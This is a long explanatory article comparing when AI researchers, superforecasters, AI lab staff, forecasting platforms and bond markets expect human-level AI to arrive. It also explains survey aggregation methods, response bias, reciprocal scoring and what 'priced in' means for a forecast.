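# How forecasters, AI researchers and financial markets disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, and whether progress is already priced in

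## Who is forecasting, what they forecast, and what "priced in" means

Human-level artificial intelligence, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is roughly AI that can do people's intellectual work as well as people do it, although each survey and forecasting site has its own definition. Several groups publish estimates of when it will arrive, and these differ by decades. Heads of leading AI companies say it will take a few years, while the typical published researcher or trained forecaster has more often named a year near the middle of the century. Some observers treat each new model as a reason to expect AGI sooner. Others say they expected the fast progress of recent years and their dates already allow for it.

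Both disputes depend partly on how each group's view is measured. Survey answers, tournament entries and bond prices are different kinds of evidence, and the people who produce them have different reasons to be accurate.

### The groups and how each produces a number

The large surveys of AI researchers sample people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run several times since 2016. It asks for probabilities or dates for a list of milestones and reports the median answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and RAND staff checked, credits such surveys with large samples and direct knowledge of the technology. It also points out that experts have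 no track record on AGI itself, and that a change of wording can shift the answers by decades. Respondents gain nothing by being right, because nobody will pay them for correctly forecasting a date that far off.

Surveys of published authors include few lab staff, the employees of the companies that build the most capable models. Their views reach the public mostly through essays and interviews, often by chief executives. Because they aren't all answering the same question, there is no lab-staff median to compare with other groups' forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of these companies expect AGI within one to four years. Lab staff have the advantage of seeing unreleased systems, but they also profit through their shares and salaries if investors believe their forecasts, even if the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

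Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved quickly. Their best-documented AI forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. According to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the tournament's AI timelines, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophic risk. The rules rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's accuracy. Entrants competed in teams for money, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Organisers cannot wait until a date such as 2060 to award prizes, so prizes for the longest-range questions cannot depend on whether the forecasts prove correct. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also acknowledges that nobody has evaluated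 superforecasters over such long horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

Platform forecasters are self-selected. Anyone can enter a prediction on Metaculus, an open forecasting site, which combines the entries into a community forecast and scores users once the outcome is known. On prediction markets, participants trade, and the price serves as the forecast. Users of these platforms earn points and standing or, on some markets, money. Sarma and colleagues credit Metaculus with good calibration on short-term questions, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They are more cautious about long-term questions, because a bettor's stake is locked up for years and a rich participant could move the price in a thinly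 traded market.

Specialist forecasters, such as the AI Futures Project, are small teams that build explicit models. An influential early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, which uses estimates of the brain's computing power to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, then projects when that much will be attainable. The result depends heavily on the inputs. Cotra's own gave about a 46% chance that the necessary computation would be attainable by 2050. When Hadshar and the institute used some of the XPT superforecasters' estimates instead, but kept Cotra's distribution for the computation required, the model gave about 20%. Explicit models let readers see which assumptions to dispute, and specialists who turn out to be right gain reputation and influence.

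Bond investors mostly don't state opinions about AI, so economists infer their expectations from government bond prices. They look at the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years, or dead, have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore argue in *AGI and the EMH* that a widespread expectation of transformative AI soon would push up long-term real rates, whether investors expected it to go well or badly. Unlike survey respondents, investors have money at stake, but it is less clear that a correct bet on AI timelines would make them money.

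### What a median date leaves out

A single-year forecast such as "2050" usually summarizes a probability distribution, which gives the chance that human-level AI will arrive in each year and the chance that it never will. Adding up the chances through a given year gives the probability that it arrives by then. The median is the year in which this total reaches 50%.

Figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) show how much the shortening can hide. The institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, using a demanding definition of its own. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 and 75% on 2065. The year 2050 is therefore a conditional median, one that sets aside the futures in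 which the agreement never comes or comes after 2100. Multiplying by 80% puts those futures back and gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which moves the ordinary median to the late 2050s. (The sum is rough, because each figure is itself a middle value across many people.)

For some purposes, the probability of early arrival matters more than the median. A ministry deciding whether to prepare for AGI in the 2030s needs to know that the forecast gives a 20% chance by 2039, because a median of 2050 is equally consistent with a 2% chance by then.

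A group median also hides disagreement between people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and about half from the uncertainty each expert expressed. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

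### Two meanings of "priced in"

The phrase "priced in" comes from finance, where news is priced in if an asset's price already reflects it. The idea rests on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that market prices already reflect what investors know. If a share were clearly underpriced given public information, investors would buy it for profit, raising its price until it was no longer underpriced. The price would then move only on news that investors didn't expect.

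People arguing about AI timelines also describe progress as "priced in" to a forecast. If someone was sure in January that a much better model would appear by December, and their AGI date took that into account, they have no reason to change the date when the model appears. In a 2023 essay on AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith urges readers to account for expected progress deliberately. He had expected language models to improve fast, but still felt a jolt when he used the new ones. He argues that if progress is predictable, people should already hold the beliefs they would form after seeing it.

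For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) starts from a trend in which the length of task that models can complete doubles every 170 days. If the trend continues, models will complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability in about four years, after eight or nine doublings. A model that matches the trend gives someone who holds this forecast no reason to expect an earlier date, however much it improves on its predecessor. The further a model falls above or below the trend, the stronger the reason to change the forecast.

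News can be priced in for a forecaster but not for a market, or vice versa. A share price may jump on a release that an attentive forecaster had expected, because other investors had not. Or the price may not move, while a survey respondent who had not been following the field moves their forecast ten years earlier.

A price is also harder to translate into a date. Chow and colleagues explain in an appendix that an asset price reflects the discounted value of future cash flows. The share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, therefore depends on expectations of how much AI will earn and how much of that Alphabet will keep, as well as on the interest rate investors apply. They prefer to use real interest rates partly for this reason, and they conclude from the low long-term rates of early 2023 that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the market is badly wrong.

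The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) supports the conclusion that AGI will arrive late only if someone profits by correcting a mistaken interest rate. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* denies that anyone does. It argues that an investor who bets on short timelines ties up capital until AGI arrives, when the investor will be either dead or too rich for the winnings to matter. The sensible response to short timelines is to spend more now, but one person's extra spending doesn't move a national interest rate. A reader's comment on Chow and colleagues' appendix contrasts this with shares, where correctly betting on which company will do well is profitable. The objection weakens the inference from low rates to investors expecting AGI late, but it doesn't show that bond investors expect AGI soon.

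### Why a sound forecast has no predictable drift

Having the expected news priced into a forecast has an exact counterpart in probability theory. If a forecaster knows today that next year's evidence will, on average, raise a probability, then the probability is too low today. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence*; textbooks, as LessWrong's reference page of the same title notes, call it the law of total expectation. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E, it reads:

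P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. She also thinks there is a 60% chance of a certain research breakthrough in the next few years, and says that the breakthrough would raise her figure to 65%. The rule then fixes what she must believe if it does not come:

0.50 = 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × x, so x = 0.11 ÷ 0.40 = 0.275

Without a breakthrough, her figure has to fall to 27.5%. The possible drop of 22.5 points is less likely than the possible rise of 15, so it has to be larger for the two to balance (60% of 15 and 40% of 22.5 are both 9). If she would still say 50% without a breakthrough, her numbers are inconsistent, and her figure today should be 59%.

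In practice, her forecast would usually fall in small steps as months pass without a breakthrough. If half of the 60% chance belonged to the first half of the period, an uneventful first half would take her from 50% to about 44%. This decline is easy to overlook because uneventful months don't make headlines the way launches do. A forecaster who reacts to launches but ignores uneventful months will drift towards earlier dates even when progress is exactly as fast as expected.

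The rule applies to the average change, so a forecaster can still think one direction is more likely. The forecaster in the example rightly thinks a rise is more likely than a fall. Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) gives the example of someone who already mostly believes a universal law. The next observation will probably confirm the law and raise their confidence slightly, but there is a small chance that it will be a counterexample that disproves the law. Carlsmith adds that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

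The rule also doesn't apply to median dates. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance to arrival in 2040 and 40% to arrival in 2060 has a median of 2040. Once the true date is known, the median will either stay at 2040 or move to 2060, so it predictably drifts later. The rule does apply to the average date, which is 2048 in this example. Repeated revisions in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence of bad forecasting in a published median than in a probability for a fixed year.

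Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the principle into a test that doesn't require judging what the right forecast was. They measure movement by summing the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p). For a sound forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Somebody who often changes their mind without becoming more certain fails the test. The breakthrough example passes because the expected squared change is about 0.034 and uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.25 to about 0.216.

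In the test, more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events moved their forecasts about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. On the sports-betting exchange Betfair, price movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once the economists had removed very rapid fluctuations. But sports bets, which settle within hours and pay the winner, are very different from thirty-year bonds. The test also only works with probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values, such as expected dates, can never fail it, however wildly the values swing, unless we also know how uncertain the forecaster was.

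### Forecasters and researchers in 2022 and 2026

The common claim that forecasters are more cautious about AI than the people who work on it held in the 2022 tournament but not on the LEAP panel in spring 2026. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the median superforecaster in the tournament expected "advanced AI", defined by a list of four tests, by 2060, and the median expert by 2046. On the institute's LEAP panel, the conditional median for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

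The two pairs of dates come from different people using different definitions, so the difference between one year's dates and the other's doesn't show how far anyone's forecast moved. Within each pair, both groups answered the same question, and the group with the earlier date changed from one pair to the other. The label "forecasters" also covers groups with different dates. On 31 October 2022, the day the tournament's entrants stopped updating their forecasts, the Metaculus community's median for its stricter AGI question was 2040, twenty years earlier than the superforecasters' date and six years earlier than the experts'.

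## What AI researchers expect

Thousands of researchers have answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), compared with fewer than a hundred experts who took part in the 2022 tournament. The survey's questions have stayed almost the same since 2016, so it is the best record of how opinion in the field has changed. In 2016, researchers as a group gave human-level AI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2061. By the latest round, in December 2024, that date had moved to 2042.

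The survey's term for human-level AI is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, to consider when such machines would be feasible rather than adopted, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Machines that outperformed every scientist and programmer but couldn't wire a house would not qualify as HLMI.

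| Fieldwork | Authors invited from | Respondents and response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | Rate somewhat higher than in 2023 | 2061 |
| June to August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 2059 or 2060 |
| October 2023 | Six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 |
| December 2024 | The same six | 2,052 replies (10%), 1,580 analysed | 2042 |

NeurIPS and ICML are the two big machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the main account of the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, gives 2060 as the 2022 round's date for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The original write-up, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, gives 37 years, which would be 2059. The figures for the fourth round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business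 news site.

The expected date barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier before the end of 2024. The shift seems to reflect a real change in researchers' opinions. AI Impacts had meanwhile widened its sample from two venues to six, which could have made the date earlier by itself, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two.

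Before this, researchers had not been moving towards earlier dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers. The survey also went back to people who had answered in 2016, and as a group they moved the date by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI from 2062 to 2076. Different wording may explain part of this shift, since AI Impacts notes that the 2019 team changed many of the questions.

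The newest answers are also fairly old. They came in 21 months before publication, so they predate every model released in 2025 and 2026.

### How the answers become one date

AI Impacts computed the published date of 2047 in several steps. The date is not a typical respondent's answer, and no respondent in 2023 was asked to draw a probability curve.

Each respondent gave three numbers. Half of them, chosen at random, gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the "fixed-probabilities" version). The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years" version). Either way, each answer pairs a time t with a probability p.

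AI Impacts then fitted a curve to each person's three pairs. It used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and climb towards 100%, with two adjustable parameters, a shape k and a scale θ. If F(t; k, θ) is the probability that such a curve gives to arrival within t years, the computer picks the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁; k, θ))² + (p₂ − F(t₂; k, θ))² + (p₃ − F(t₃; k, θ))²

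Finally, AI Impacts averaged the fitted curves year by year. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 48% and 7%. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's date, even though the first researcher is nearly certain that HLMI will arrive by then and the third is nearly certain that it won't.

A few extreme answers would dominate a simple average of the years. Among respondents in 2023 who gave the number of years until a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310.

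Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the 2023 data to see how much each of these choices matters. The choice of curve mattered least. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points, and some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance of reaching a particular survey milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Even so, the group result hardly changed when Adamczewski used flexible curves that pass through all three points.

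Whether the curves are combined by mean or median matters more. In each year, the median ignores how far the most extreme forecasts lie from the rest. It is therefore below the mean in the early years, when most researchers give low probabilities and a minority gives high ones, and above it in later years. Adamczewski prefers the median because it gives the same result whether taken over probabilities or over years, but he has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

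The mean barely distinguishes a small probability from a tiny one. Forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, and if the first forecaster lowers the 1% to 0.1%, the average falls only to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds is more sensitive, giving about 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. But it fails on the ESPAI data because in almost any year some of the fitted curves are so close to 0 or 1 that they alone would determine the result.

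Adamczewski's largest change is to merge the answers to two questions. Some respondents were asked about automating every task and others about automating every occupation, and the dates for occupations were decades later. He treats the two questions as being about the same thing. Together with his other changes, the merger moves the 50% date from 2047 to 2073 and the 20% date from 2031 to 2048, while the 80% date comes slightly closer, from 2110 to 2103. Anyone who thinks the two questions describe different events has no reason to accept the merger, and Adamczewski himself is only moderately confident in it.

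A smaller difference in wording also has a large effect. In 2023, people who answered the fixed-probabilities version of the HLMI question gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while people who answered the fixed-years version gave a 50% chance within 34. The survey assigned the versions at random, so the gap comes from the wording and not from differences between respondents. The headline date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers, which correspond to 2040 and 2057.

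This makes the survey a poor guide to the exact year, but it affects the comparison between rounds less, because each round used the same two versions. Even the longer of the two figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

### How far researchers disagree with each other

Individual answers vary widely. Among respondents to the 2023 survey who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, 15% said seven years or fewer and 15% said fifty or more, so the middle 70% of answers fell between 2030 and 2073. The other half of the sample estimated the chance of HLMI within 20 years. Of these respondents, 15% put the chance at 4% or less and another 15% put it at 75% or more.

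Adamczewski thinks any summary of the results should include the range of answers. In his merged version, the middle half of researchers gave full automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%. He would drop the date for a 50% chance and say that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103.

In the published charts, the band of uncertainty around the group's curve is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. Grace and colleagues explain that this is only because the sample was larger, which gives a more precise estimate of the average. The respondents had not converged, though the charts can give that impression.

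Some of the disagreement is related to where researchers studied. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who did so in North America. This difference seems unlikely to reflect technical knowledge, because both groups publish at the same conferences.

### Who answers and who doesn't

About 15% of the researchers who received an invitation took the survey in 2023, and about 10% did in 2024. If researchers who expect AGI soon are more willing to respond, the survey dates will be earlier than researchers as a whole expect.

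Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the response rate is normal for a survey of this size. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys which suggests a rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. But a sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal, so evidence about who responded is more useful.

AI Impacts writes individually to every author it can find from the six venues, offers payment and sends many reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few people left because they objected to the questions. AI Impacts also looked up details of many who had not replied. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they make up only about a tenth of this population of authors. People with a first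 degree from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. Since they expect HLMI earlier, a representative sample would have produced a slightly earlier date.

Grace's strongest check addresses critics' suspicion that people worried about AI wiping out humanity are over-represented. She looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence about the risk figures, but it doesn't show that the dates are unbiased, because researchers who find the idea of human-level AI silly may delete the invitation. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up around 10% of non-respondents. She thinks even that is probably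 too high, and that it would change the results little.

According to Portfolio, the team that ran the 2024 round thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also under-represented. Reminders and payments cannot fix this, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through their publications, and these companies have been publishing less and less at the six venues.

### How much their judgement is worth

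Researchers know which technical problems remain unsolved. Someone who has spent years trying to get robots to handle cloth, or models to learn from a few examples, knows better than an outsider what a polished demonstration leaves out.

AI Impacts has tried to use this knowledge more directly. It asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area covered a third of the distance in ten years, the remaining two-thirds should take another twenty at the same pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, not far from the 24 years that the direct question produced. The method assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, against 17% who said the first half, so 19 years may be too long. However,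 HLMI requires human-level performance at everything, so its arrival depends on the slowest area, and the median doesn't show how long that area will take.

Researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't necessarily think it is far away. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while only 19.4% said current methods are enough. In the same poll, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Because 52.4% and 66% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents must think both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is already here or at most five years away.

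The poll is small, and it defines AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a far easier standard to meet than HLMI. Comparing its dates with ESPAI's 2042 estimate therefore can't show that researchers have changed their minds since 2024.

People usually discount AI researchers' forecasts because the researchers specialize in something other than forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress. An expert on computer vision, for example, has no special insight into how much companies will spend on chips in 2035. Surveying thousands of people reduces the effect of errors that differ from person to person, since these partly cancel out in the average, but it would not correct an error that most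 of the field shared, such as underestimating future spending.

The wording effects are the clearest sign that respondents don't start the survey with settled forecasts. Someone with a worked-out view of when HLMI will come should give compatible answers whether asked for a year or a probability, but as a group these researchers did not. Many were probably estimating a date or probability for the first time, in a survey that takes about 15 minutes.

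Respondents also have less reason to think hard because they are not rewarded for accuracy, though academics have little to gain from naming an exciting date.

Grace doesn't claim much more than this for the forecasts. In the FAQ she calls them rough estimates that should prompt more dedicated analysis, and says nobody should act on the exact numbers. She argues that a government deciding whether to regulate AI now or wait ten years is already betting on a timeline, and she would rather it consulted many fairly well-informed people than relied on an official's unstated hunch. This is a good argument for running the survey, but it gives no reason to prefer the survey to other forecasts made with more time, training or money at stake.

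### What staff at an AI company expect

ESPAI largely misses lab staff, who rarely answer standard questions in large numbers. One exception is a survey by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which reached the press in October 2026. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the company polled 1,334 of its employees in August, while the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The public figure rose to 44% when Morning Consult asked again in September.

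TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of Anthropic employees, and about the same share of the American public, thought an existing system could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten employees expected AI to manage such a study on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of Americans said AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of employees.

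TecnoAndroid takes this as evidence against the idea that staff are more optimistic because they see better models, which it says would also lead them to rate today's AI more highly. That doesn't quite follow, because an employee who has seen several generations of models may have learned how quickly they improve and still agree with an outsider about what the current one can do. People who expect rapid progress are also probably more inclined to join an AI company, in which case their optimism came before any inside knowledge.

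Anthropic's employees thought that AI could do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers in general said 28%. Among Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI, the figure was 40%. The kind of work people do and how much they use AI for it therefore account for about a quarter of the 47-point gap.

These results don't show how far lab staff differ from published researchers, because the comparison group was the general public and nobody was asked about HLMI. The forecasts may even be compatible. AI could make one Nobel-level discovery long before it does every task better and more cheaply than people, so a researcher who dates HLMI to 2042 might still agree with the 91%. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage, gives a more demanding forecast: the median employee thought that by the end of 2030 AI could do 95% of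 the work of developing a new AI model.

Like other lab staff, Anthropic's employees have both inside knowledge and a financial interest in optimism. No survey of academics has described an economy like the one their forecasts imply. Anthropic's researchers used questionnaire answers from staff and the public to calculate the growth in American output that each group's views implied for 2030. The median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public, compared with actual growth of 2.2% in the year before the questionnaire.

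## What superforecasters expect

Superforecasters' predicted dates for human-level AI deserve more weight if skill at forecasting elections, wars and economic figures carries over to forecasting a technology that nobody has built yet.

### How they earn the title and how they work

Most superforecasters come from a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. According to Murphy and colleagues, entrants qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year. The rest come from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose owner, Good Judgment Inc., names highly accurate users as superforecasters. People who finish near the top by luck tend to do worse the next year, but the superforecasters kept their lead through several years of geopolitical questions, so luck can't explain most of it.

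Superforecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. To forecast whether a certain prime minister will lose office this year, they first find out how often prime ministers lose office. If it happens in one year out of five, they start at 20%. They might raise that to 25% after news of a revolt in the party, then adjust it by a few points at a time as more news arrives. People who start with the revolt tend to overestimate the chance, because a vivid story makes it easy to forget that most revolts fail.

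Nobody has built human-level AI, so it has no base rate in this simple sense. A forecaster can still count how long people have tried. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for such cases, says that if something has not happened in n years of trying, the chance that it happens within the next m years is:

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something hasn't happened in n years of trying, the chance that it will happen reaches 50% after another n + 1 years. AI research became an organised field in 1956 and by 2022 had gone 66 years without reaching human level, so the rule gives a 50% chance of reaching it within another 67 years, by 2089. A superforecaster would treat that date as a starting point and move it earlier to account for rising investment or impressive new models.

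The best argument for forecasting from the historical record is that it includes delays nobody foresaw, while a detailed forecast can only include the obstacles its author has thought of. Several teams in the 2022 tournament reasoned like this. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes one team that traced its disagreements to whether members took this approach. Some extrapolated from the models of the previous year or two, while others took the "long view" that AI was an idea about 75 years old, with a history of optimistic predictions that had overlooked the difficulties. Another team pointed to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work. Outsiders may also be less prone to groupthink than people whose colleagues all expect AGI soon.

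The method's weakness is that the forecaster has to choose which years to count. If the count starts in 2012, when neural networks pulled clearly ahead of other methods at recognising images, Laplace's rule gives 2033 instead of 2089, and the rule offers no way to decide which start is right. It also counts every year as an equal attempt, although far more money and computing power went into AI in 2022 than in 1966. If progress is accelerating, a forecaster who starts from the distant past and adjusts in small steps may underestimate it for years.

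Superforecasters also learned their skill by seeing and correcting their mistakes, which nobody can do with thirty-year forecasts. Hadshar and the institute acknowledge little evidence that superforecasters' advantage extends to technical subjects or to events unlike anything in the past. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. Superforecasters' arguments are worth reading because of their record, but it is a weak reason to prefer their AGI date to an expert's.

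### The 2022 tournament

Hadshar and the institute count 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the XPT, though some accounts reverse the two numbers. The split matters little for AI dates, because most of the 169 participants didn't forecast one. The median for "advanced AI" uses forecasts from 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts. Only nine of those experts specialised in AI, and the others worked on subjects such as nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general.

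Over four stages, participants revised their own forecasts and worked in teams. Each team summarized its members' main arguments. The prizes rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy, so experts who knew something important had a reason to explain it to the superforecasters.

For the question about advanced AI, participants forecast when a single, publicly known system would pass four tests. It had to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions competently across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. They also forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. After the tournament, the institute sent participants a follow-up survey with two more demanding definitions.

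| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median year (90% interval) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Follow-up: cheap AI can fully replace human labor, or transforms the world as much, by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
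| Follow-up: world output grows more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |

The 2060 date, often the only one quoted, is for a system that passes four tests. In the follow-up survey, which covered something closer to what most people mean by AGI, the typical superforecaster gave a 13% chance of it arriving by 2070. Saying that superforecasters expected AGI in 2060 therefore greatly overstates their confidence.

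However, 2060 may be too late, because the date reflects doubts about the question as well as about AI. Some teams doubted that anyone would build a system specifically for these four tests. One team expected the question to resolve only when a much more capable system happened to pass all four, and noted that its makers might not care about proving it could win an old video game.

The follow-up answers also contradict each other. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, which meant by the end of 2072, but only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070. Their median chance of 15% growth in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts made the same error by a wider margin, with medians of 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Participants answered the follow-up alone and weren't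 paid for accuracy. But they had just spent up to four months on related questions, and many still had no settled view.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

For questions about the distant future, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster predicts what other participants will answer, and scores better the closer the prediction is to their answers.

Forecasters can be scored on how closely they predict other forecasters' answer. A forecaster who thinks the others are well informed, careful and honest should expect their answer to be near the truth, so her best guess about the truth is also her best guess about their answer. She can improve her score by researching the question, and the organisers can pay her within months.

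The method stops working as intended when a forecaster thinks the others are wrong. Suppose she has good reasons to expect advanced AI in 2035 but knows that most superforecasters will say 2060. She gets the best score by predicting that they will say 2060, whether or not they are right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people in the tournament who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. That would be reassuring if they had been the best at predicting real events, but they may just have held more typical views, which made other people easier for them to predict.

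*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, despite rewards for persuasion, neither group had materially changed the other's views on threats to humanity after four months of discussion. An earlier version of the study, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), found that the groups disagreed most about the risks from AI.

The superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive converged during the tournament. The spread of their median estimates, measured by standard deviation, fell by 38%. Among the nine AI specialists it rose by 35%, though one changed answer could cause that in such a small group. The superforecasters may have converged because they shared good evidence or because they drifted towards the group's opinion, and these figures don't show which.

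### The standing panel

The institute's newer evidence comes from LEAP, which started in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Panelists receive five or six questions roughly once a month and explain their answers in writing.

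Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and superforecasters earn $1,000. Yet superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 for experts. Panelists can also win prizes for accuracy, which the institute measures with proper scoring rules, under which people do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. Under one such rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect an average penalty of 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.30 if she says 100%.

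Fewer than one in ten of the experts invited took part, and those who did were not typical. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and the main results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for differences that the institute didn't record, such as how interesting someone finds the subject. Selection is less of a worry among the superforecasters, because the institute invited 67 and has 60 on the panel.

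The panel's main advantage over a one-off survey is that the same people answer again. If the median moves between waves, the institute can check whether individuals changed their minds or a different mix of people replied.

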